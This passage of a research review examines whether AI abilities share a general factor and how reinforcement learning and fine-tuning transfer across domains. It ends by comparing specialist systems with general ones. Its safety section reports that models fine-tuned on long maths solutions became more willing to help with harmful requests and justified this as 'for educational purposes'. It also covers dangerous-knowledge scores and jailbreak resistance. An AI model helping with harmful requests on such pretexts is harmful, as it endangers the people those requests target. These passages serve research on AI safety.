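The error was 0.27 with one ability per model and 0.24 with eight further dimensions. The formula typically gave the actual result a 76% chance with one ability and a 79% chance with all nine numbers. This gain is small, especially since Wang and colleagues used a generous test. They estimated each model's leanings from the same questions they used to test the predictions, and hid one result at a time only when estimating the questions' own values.

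Some of the remaining error comes from chance, because the researchers ran each question only once per model. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, even a forecast of exactly 80% has an average error of 0.50. The drop of 0.03 is one ninth of the total error, but it must be a larger share of the error that better knowledge of the models could remove.

Wang and colleagues ran a more practical test with vLLM Semantic Router, a commercial router that sorts questions into categories and sends each category to the model that did best on it in training. They let the router learn from their training questions and choose among all 26 models. The models it chose answered 80.9% of the test questions correctly, which was no better than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same total cost.

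Choosing a model by subject worked better on SPROUT, an older collection with 13 models and 44,241 questions, where giving each benchmark to a single model beat sending harder questions to stronger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety among older models. Developers now train nearly all leading models as generalists, whereas older collections can include specialised programming models like StarCoder. In a set with both cheap and expensive models, differences in general ability outweigh each model's strengths in particular subjects, but those strengths can still matter when choosing between models that are about equally good. Wang and colleagues add that future models may specialise more, so their result, which covers models companies currently sell, doesn't rule out more specialised ones.

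### Two models with the same total

Models can have similar scores on a benchmark and succeed at different tasks within it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about a hundred software engineering tasks, with five runs of each. The task scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six.

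This correlation compares two models' scores across tasks, while the benchmark correlations compare two tests' scores across models. The two can differ greatly because a model's unusually high and low scores on single tasks mostly cancel out in a total. Suppose a model's score on each task is typically 25 points above or below what its general level predicts, and these deviations are independent. Its average over a hundred tasks will typically be only 2.5 points from the predicted average. A table of benchmark totals can therefore have a very large general factor even when the models are quite uneven across tasks.

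In mathematics, by contrast, stronger models can solve nearly everything that weaker ones solve. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on translating material from advanced textbooks into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. All nine models solved the same 129 of the 341 tasks, and none solved another 59. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the stronger one solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The 129 tasks that every model solved inflate that percentage, but in the median pair the stronger model failed only two tasks that the weaker one solved. The results for individual textbooks also showed no broad specialisation.

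Failures also overlap in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), where nine models solved between 28% and 75% of 255 human-written puzzles. All nine failed on 17 of the puzzles. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than five. When the researchers combined several models to solve more puzzles, the useful extra solutions came from a previous-generation model, not from the second-best current one.

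Unevenness between tasks does little for anyone who wants a narrow system. A model that fixes one program and fails on a similar one is less reliable, but that does not make it a software specialist. A specialist would have to be weaker in other fields, and Wang and colleagues found little unevenness of that kind.

### Measuring what each question demands

Benchmark totals also hide differences because most benchmarks test several abilities at once. A physics exam requires reading, calculation and attention as well as knowledge of physics. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) separates these abilities by rating how much of each a question requires.

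The ADeLe method has 18 scales, each running from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how long and how unusual a task is. A language model followed written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may require level 4 in social understanding and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

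The researchers then tested 15 models. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, defines a model's score for an ability as the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. These separate scores can explain failures that their average can't. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average of 2.25 is higher than the question's 1.25, but the model should fail because it scores only 2 on the ability for which the question demands 4.

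Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores mostly followed model size, while models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning, learning, abstraction and social understanding. Developers therefore seem to have at least two ways to improve a model, which affect different capabilities. A fairly small model trained heavily in reasoning could reason well but know comparatively little. However, this evidence comes from comparing existing models, which can differ in more than size and reasoning training.

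The profiles also predict results on new questions. Microsoft reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be the chance that, given one question GPT-4o gets right and one it gets wrong, the method rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly. The ADeLe Team put that chance at 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For unfamiliar tasks it was 0.85 for GPT-4o, and between 0.73 and 0.85 across all 15 models.

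None of this shows that models differ from one another in 18 independent ways. Zhou and colleagues report only moderate correlations between the scales, but they correlated the demands of questions, not the abilities of models. A question can require physics without social understanding even if every model that is good at physics is also good at social understanding.

ADeLe does show a weakness in the case for a single shared ability. Many benchmarks require abilities they aren't meant to measure, so their scores could correlate because the tests draw on some of the same abilities, as Thomson proposed for people. For example, Microsoft mentions logical reasoning tests that also depend heavily on specialist knowledge. The underlying abilities may be less closely linked than the benchmark totals are.

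The same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another simply because the second is harder. A general ability would produce the same gap, so a large difference between two scores is not enough to show specialisation.

### Weaknesses that all models share

The ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis misses any ability that every model in a table has, or that every model lacks, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. They therefore think it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities when their profiles are widely described as "jagged", meaning that they can do very hard things but fail at some easy ones. They also object that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. That is a fair description of many of the tests that dominate his first component, but less so of those that dominate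 his second.

The point about the blind spot is right, but models can have jagged profiles and still share a large general factor. If a weakness at counting objects lowered every model's score by the same number of points, all the models would look jagged compared with people, but the general factor would not change, because correlations depend only on differences between models.

No single index can rank people and models correctly on both abstract visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people do almost perfectly on puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the opposite. A version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2026 therefore includes groups of people and scores every test-taker on four abilities: abstract problem-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, working as an agent, and answering questions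 like those in older benchmarks. The best models were ahead of every human group in science, scoring 94.6% on GPQA Diamond compared with 81.2% for experts in the field, but human experts were still ahead on abstract problems.

These four abilities depend heavily on assumptions. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed with each other only under the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Four abilities predicted hidden scores much better than one did, but the data included people, so this doesn't show that four are necessary to describe the differences between models.

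In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google set out to collect easy questions that models get wrong. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when tested repeatedly, these five models on average got all four questions right on every try for only 85.8% of the families.

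Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths, and 23% from miscounting objects. He also reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so wrong answers were about twice as common on questions with images as on those without, a clear difference but smaller than the 73% alone suggests.

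The exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd. Given repeated tries, the top five models produced correct answers for every question family, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than missing skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models' vision.

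Weaknesses that language models share on text tasks have been shrinking. The SimpleBench team wrote over 200 trick questions and everyday problems on which people with a high-school education did better than any model. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The site once reported that this beat every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since crossed out that claim. SimpleBench had a weight of 0.27 on Burnham's first component, close to the highest. Models that were better at science and programming tended to do better on SimpleBench too, even though the team designed it to expose what models lacked.

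A weakness that every model shares is a poor basis for safety, because it may disappear as general capability rises, and developers can train it away once a benchmark has drawn attention to it. *HumanSightBench*, for example, suggests using its results to decide what new training data to collect.

### Dangerous knowledge and other safety traits

The most important question for narrow AI is whether dangerous abilities and safe behaviour rise with the general factor. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each model from the first principal component of ordinary benchmark results. They then correlated these scores with the models' results on tests that other researchers used to measure safety.

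Many of these safety tests mostly measured capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, for example, which asks for moral judgements about everyday situations. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Other traits, such as social bias and resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions), followed capability much less closely.

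In tests by Ren and colleagues, more capable models had more dangerous knowledge. The tests included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The strong negative correlation they found between WMDP scores and general capability is easy to misread. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model, so correct answers lowered the WMDP score. If accuracy correlates with capability at 0.9, the safety score correlates with it at −0.9.

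Data from 2026 also suggest that models' abilities in dangerous biology and chemistry rise with their other scientific abilities. The four-ability version of Epoch AI's index groups WMDP's biology and chemistry questions under the same ability as GPQA's science questions and FrontierMath. The best model scored 87.5% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 60.5% for human experts. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model could guide somebody through difficult laboratory work, but these results give no sign that dangerous biology has lagged behind the rest of science.

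The evidence on cyberattacks is more indirect. Breaking into a computer system takes programming skill and long stretches of work with tools. If agentic benchmarks depend on the same abilities, Burnham's second component suggests that models with the same general level could differ noticeably in how dangerous their hacking abilities are. Epoch AI made a separate cybersecurity index to show such differences. But many customers pay for programming and agentic work, so developers have little commercial reason to make a general model that is weak at them.

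Instruction-following is the clearest case of a trait that can change separately from general capability. Hardy and colleagues found that it depends on fine-tuning and hardly at all on model size, so developers can make a model more obedient without making it more capable. This helps when the instructions restrict what the model may do, but it also makes the model more useful to criminals unless its developers have trained it to refuse them.

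## Whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers can test whether one skill supports another by training identical copies of a model, each in a different domain, and testing every copy in all the domains. Any difference between the copies then comes from the training or from chance, whereas the models in a benchmark table differ in many ways at once. Gains that spread to other domains would fit Burnham's deep world better than his contingent one.

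### Rewards for correct answers

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the most common algorithm, then compares each reward with the others for the same problem:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

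Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The only correct solutions the model learns from are those it produces itself. If all eight answers are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

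### Six domains, one at a time

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain. The six domains were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. A small language model judged the science answers, and ordinary programs checked the rest. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters gave very similar results.

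Mathematics, code and science improved even when the model trained on something else, while logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with their own data. Within a domain, outside training raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. Scores rose readily on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, but much less on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. On ARC-AGI, where the models started close to zero, training in other domains made almost no difference.

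The gap can be large on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Other researchers had trained three models from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, mostly on mathematics and science, and all three scored 1% or less. A version that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains, including zebra puzzles, scored 39%.

Training on harder problems in one domain also made some transfer worse. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a set of harder mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on the simple programming exercises of HumanEval. Training on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. This result gives little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' worry that tasks will interfere with each other, although the six-domain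 run used six times as many problems in total.

### What the starting score hides

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report some of the most surprising transfer between domains. They wrote over 100 programs that generate problems and check answers, and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before training and after training in a different domain.

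| Tested on | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
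| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 percentage points, nearly doubling it, even though the model hardly learned to play. Its reward in training levelled off early, and in a separate experiment, training on some games raised the score on an unseen game from 0% to only 3.3%. The algebra gain therefore probably came from something other than skill at games, perhaps a habit of working step by step or of giving the final answer in the form that the checking program expects. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded correct formatting during training and attribute part of the early rise in reward to it.

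All the starting scores in the table are below 30%. A model can score low because it doesn't know the answers or because it doesn't present them properly. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that makes this ambiguity easier to see. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains.

| Tested on | Before | After mathematics | After science | After logic | After puzzles |
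|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 36–42 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8–11 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 21.5 | 29.2 |
| Logic | 20–22 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 97.7 | 32.9 |
| Puzzles | 2–3 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 29.0 |

The pattern resembles the one Cheng and colleagues found. Mathematics scores rise by 18 points or more whatever the model trains on, while logic scores exceed 33% only when the model trains on logic data. Training on mathematics also raises the science score from 10% to 19.6%, but this is no evidence that the model got better at science. The science questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Both scores are below that, and a model that starts at 10% must often be failing to give a usable answer.

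A third experiment shows how much of an average gain can come from such cases. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8% to 43.8%. Two tests account for more than half of that rise. The model's score went from 9.2% to 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, and from 10.9% to 42.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU-Pro's questions have up to ten options, so before this training the model did no better than chance. Mathematics problems can't have taught it the law and biology that MMLU-Pro covers, so much of that knowledge must already have been in the model, and the training brought it out.

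Cheng and colleagues tried to stop formatting from affecting their results by training every copy until its scores stopped rising, which gave each one time to learn the format. They also checked their results on the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start. Their finding that logic, simulation and tables gain little from training in other domains is fairly reliable, because learning the format would have made transfer look larger.

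### What one shared ability would predict

Suppose these gains come from a single shared ability. If training in one domain raises that ability by s units, and each unit adds l points to the score on a test, the gain is s × l. Here s depends only on the training and l only on the test, so if puzzles are much better training than science for one outside test, they should also be better for the others.

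In *When Domains Interact*, puzzle training raised logic scores by 12.8 points and science training raised them by 3.6. On mathematics, puzzle training added 18.2 points and science training added 20.8. Science's small lead could be chance, but if both had improved a single general ability, puzzle training would have led on mathematics too. A simpler explanation is that almost any training gets this model to use the mathematics it has already learned, whereas the logic problems require something that the puzzles contain.

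The order of training mattered too. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%, but one trained on science and then mathematics scored 25.4%, about the level of guessing. If mathematics training only raised a general ability, it should not have lowered the science score.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, looked at why some domains help each other. For each domain, they calculated the gradient g, a list of how much the error would rise if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. A training step on domain a moves the parameters a small distance η against that domain's gradient, and the error on another domain b then changes by approximately

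−η g(a)·g(b),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps a also helps b. Opposite directions produce the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues warn about.

They used almost the same six domains as Cheng and colleagues, with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The gradients for tables pointed in a similar direction to those for simulation, science and logic. The gradients for mathematics and code had little in common with those for any other domain or with each other, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. Training the models gave a similar result. Training on a thousand table problems raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on a thousand mathematics problems raised it by 5.0.

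Training in other domains therefore improves mathematics, but training in mathematics does little for other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included so much mathematics and code that further training only refined those skills. Their result for simulation seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that improving at simulation required training on simulation data. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model started at only 15% on predicting a program's output, so it had more room for easy gains, some of which may again have come from formatting.

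In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that do well on one unfamiliar test also do well on others, even within a single task. The task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models on at most 128 examples from one data set and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other sets. They predicted each of these seven scores from the model's score on the familiar set, then correlated the prediction errors. This is like Spearman's correction for age, with the score on the familiar set in place of age.

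The correlations followed no overall trend. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. This would be stronger evidence against a general skill if many of the scores had not been close to the 50% expected from guessing. OPT-30B, for example, got 86% on one unfamiliar set and 49.7% on another. Scores from guessing vary by chance, so they shouldn't be expected to correlate with other scores. The study does show that success on one unfamiliar test is poor evidence of success on the next.

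### Imitation compared with reward

Developers can also teach mathematics by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In 2025, gains from this method seemed to transfer to other domains much less well than gains from reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

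| Average score | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, long solutions | Supervised, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

(For other reasoning after reinforcement learning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

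The non-reasoning tasks included following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. On some of these tasks, the supervised models scored too low for lack of knowledge to be the explanation. One model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where it had to judge, yes or no, whether an answer contained made-up information. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so this model was probably not giving usable answers.

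Huan and colleagues found that supervised training changed the models' choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. When the models were asked to write a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed how highly the model ranked 14 of the tokens in its reply. Supervised training had changed 158, and had added many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively" from the mathematics solutions. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so its writing changes less.

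Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on five skills: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. Reinforcement learning left the five fairly balanced, while supervised training raised some sharply and pushed others below their starting level. Neither method transferred well from mathematics to non-reasoning tasks. Bai and Sun's team used 14-billion-parameter models that Huan and colleagues had released, so those results don't count as a replication, but the 4-billion-parameter models the team trained itself showed a similar contrast.

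*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most of the difference came from how people had used supervised training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions and, after one pass through the data, got the same poor transfer as Huan and colleagues. When they continued for eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Scores rose from 44.1% to 63.3% in science, from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in instruction-following.

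Hou and colleagues found another unfairness in the comparison. Their reinforcement learning used eight answers per problem, while supervised training usually uses one. When they gave both methods about 138,000 answers, including wrong ones, supervised training transferred about as well as reinforcement learning. It did better when a tenth of the answers came from a stronger model and the rest from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

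Mathematics training can also have unwanted effects outside mathematics. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on long mathematics solutions became more willing to help with harmful requests. Their reasoning included justifications for helping, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". The drop in safety was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

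### Adding a skill or drawing it out

Training in one domain could improve others by teaching the model a skill that is useful in many domains. It could also make the model more reliable at using skills it had already learned in broad pretraining.

Much of the evidence suggests that training in one domain improves others by drawing out abilities the model already has. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, and they improve after almost any training. The content of the training can matter little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning,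 though so few faulty examples can't teach a model much that it doesn't know.

The effect also depends on the model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and Meta's Llama 3.2 gained 1.1. If the training had taught the models the mathematical skill, their gains should have been closer.

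Letting a model try many times gives a more direct test. If it has a probability p of solving a problem in one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If training raises its success rate from 5% to 50%, the model looks much better on a single try but hardly any better over 64. This doesn't apply to a problem the model could never solve before training, because no number of tries would have helped.

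On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model from Cheng and colleagues did better than its untrained version when both had a few tries, but the untrained version caught up at 64 tries. This suggests that training mostly drew out solutions the model could already produce. On zebra puzzles, training let models of both sizes solve problems the untrained versions did not solve even with many tries, which looks more like a new skill. The test is not decisive, because the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never caught up on AIME, and the results also change with settings that control how varied the model's answers are.

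Some transfer does seem to come from a general method that a model learned in one domain. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target. The model's science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. The game contains no science, but its solutions involve a lot of checking and backtracking, which help with many problems. Weaker models gained little from long worked solutions and mostly learned to write longer answers.

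Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. On questions from subjects such as physics and business, it scored 73.6%. An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model scored 60.4% without the tool and 52.3% with it, so the tool helped only after training. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to a transferable habit of using tools, not to knowledge of the other subjects. The gain on GPQA was much smaller, from 32.4% to 35.6%.

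Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or only draws out existing ones matters a great deal for a model without broad pretraining. A developer might pretrain a model only on chemistry and then reward it for correct chemistry answers. If reinforcement learning only draws out existing skills, the model could become excellent at chemistry while remaining very bad at hacking or persuasion. If it adds general skills, such as planning and checking work, the model would lack only knowledge of those other fields and might learn them quickly once given the right text.

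*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing this, because the researchers controlled the models' pretraining data. Reinforcement learning extended a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context. Yang, Liu and colleagues ran into the same limit unintentionally. The version of Llama with only pretraining gave no correct answers in several of their domains, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward, and they had to start from a version with further training.

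This supports the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model already has, which gives some hope for narrow systems. But only about 1% of the pretraining data had to come from the new context for reinforcement learning to produce strong transfer. On harder problems, the models also produced solutions with a different structure from those in the familiar context, so they were combining what they knew in new ways as well as repeating it.

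The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs used only a few thousand problems. Leading companies train larger models on far more problems, and transfer may be stronger there. But Burnham observes that developers pay for practice environments in particular industries, which suggests that transfer isn't strong enough to make those environments unnecessary. For a developer who wants a narrow system, the choice of pretraining data looks more important than the choice of problems used in later training, because training a broadly pretrained model only on chemistry problems could also make it better at programming, while a model pretrained without any code would probably remain unable to write a program.

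## How specialist models compare with general ones

Developers have trained many systems on much narrower data than general language models use. Some of these systems never learned language, and they include the best in the world at certain valuable tasks. Small language models trained on a single subject are rarer, and their developers have tested them less thoroughly. Most specialist language models are general models that developers adapted to a field. In recent tests, these tend to perform worse than the best general models, though the general models are often newer or larger.

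### Systems that never learned language

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, takes in a protein's amino acid sequence along with similar sequences from other species. The similar sequences contain clues to the shape, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 then predicts a position for nearly every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

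In CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold has only about 93 million parameters. DeepMind trained it on some 170,000 structures that biologists had spent half a century collecting in a public database, and then on AlphaFold's own most reliable predictions.

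WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, takes in the state of the global atmosphere on a grid with squares 28 kilometres wide. It predicts the weather one step at a time, up to 15 days ahead, along with each storm's position, strength and size (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a single specialised chip. The forecasts differ slightly from run to run, so forecasters now run the model 1,000 times for each storm to see what could happen. If the model gives a dangerous turn a 1% chance, a set of 50 forecasts misses it about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 almost never does.

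*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the *Nature* paper on the model, reports that it was at least a day ahead of leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its three-day position forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, with an average error of around 100 kilometres. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 the model had predicted that year's storm tracks better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how in October it correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first forecast a path towards Louisiana. Strength is harder to predict than position. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found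 that FGN, the type of network behind the model, predicted the tracks of about 90% of 41 storms better than a leading conventional system but still underestimated wind speeds.

DeepMind's hurricane model is narrower than a chatbot but broader than earlier hurricane models. Forecasters used to need coarse global models to predict where a storm would go and detailed local ones to predict how strong it would get. DeepMind's single network does both. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and from records of nearly 5,000 storms. That is a small number of storms for training a neural network, so much of its skill probably comes from data on ordinary weather. AlphaFold has also become broader. Its 2024 version handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and it predicted how drug-like molecules attach to proteins better than programs made only for that job.

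An even narrower model can still be competitive. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) presents a model for tropical cyclones only. It predicted short-term strength better than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model of global weather, and predicted tracks about equally well with much less computation. But beating GenCast doesn't show that the narrowest model is best, because DeepMind did not train GenCast on storm records, and FGN is about a day ahead of GenCast on tracks three or more days out, according to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). The most useful breadth for these tasks seems to be a whole field, such as weather or molecular biology, without law, programming or conversation.

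Narrow training works here because the tasks have three things in common. There is plenty of data, and it already includes the right answers. The output always has the same form, such as a list of coordinates, so the system never has to work out what somebody wants. Success is also easy to measure with a number that training can improve, such as the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Board games are easier still, because a program can play as many games as it needs and determine the winner from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone in 2017, with a separately trained network for each game.

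Many valuable jobs, by contrast, start with a request in words that can refer to almost anything, such as fixing a program or planning an experiment. AlphaFold can help develop a medicine, but it does only one step of the work, and people have to decide which protein to study and what to do with the result.

### Language models trained on a single subject

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a language model that would be very reliable in one small area and useless elsewhere. Their model, Mini-Enedina, analyses how power-transmitting shafts in machines bend and wear out under load. It has 37.5 million parameters and no general pretraining. It learned from 60,000 computer-generated problems in Portuguese, each with numerical results and a Python program that solves it.

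They tested Mini-Enedina on 6,000 problems it had not seen and report a perplexity of 1.08. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1.08 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 93%. This sounds better than it is, because much of each solution is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict, as Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge. All the solutions passed automatic checks of their structure and numbers, but 15% of those to the hardest problems didn't end where they should have.

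Mini-Enedina is narrow in its behaviour as well as its training. When the researchers asked it about history or literature, it repeated itself and produced nonsense. They had hoped it would recognise questions outside its field and decline to answer, but they argue that nonsense is at least easy to spot.

The experiment doesn't show that narrow training made the model better at engineering. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not compare it with a general model of similar size fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, which they call a priority for future work. No engineer assessed the solutions. An ordinary program produced all the training solutions, so engineers could already solve these problems without a language model. The researchers expect a billion-parameter model trained on structural mechanics to beat a general model a hundred times larger, but nobody has tested this.

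AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a stronger example. Its language model has about 150 million parameters and was trained only on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs in a formal notation. The model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a conventional logic program works out what follows. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The logic program solved 14 by itself, and 15 when GPT-4 made the suggestions. This is a rare comparison between a narrow language model and a general one in the same role, though GPT-4 had no special training for it. People had to translate each problem into the notation AlphaGeometry uses.

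Most small mathematics models were first trained on more than mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean, started as Qwen3-8B, a general model. It proved 84.6% of the theorems in a standard collection with 32 tries at each, slightly more than an earlier specialist prover with 671 billion parameters.

VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, scored 74% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model released that January with over 400 times as many parameters, scored 70%. VibeThinker is much narrower, though, scoring 47% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Weibo built VibeThinker from a mathematics model that Alibaba had made by further training its general Qwen2.5 model.

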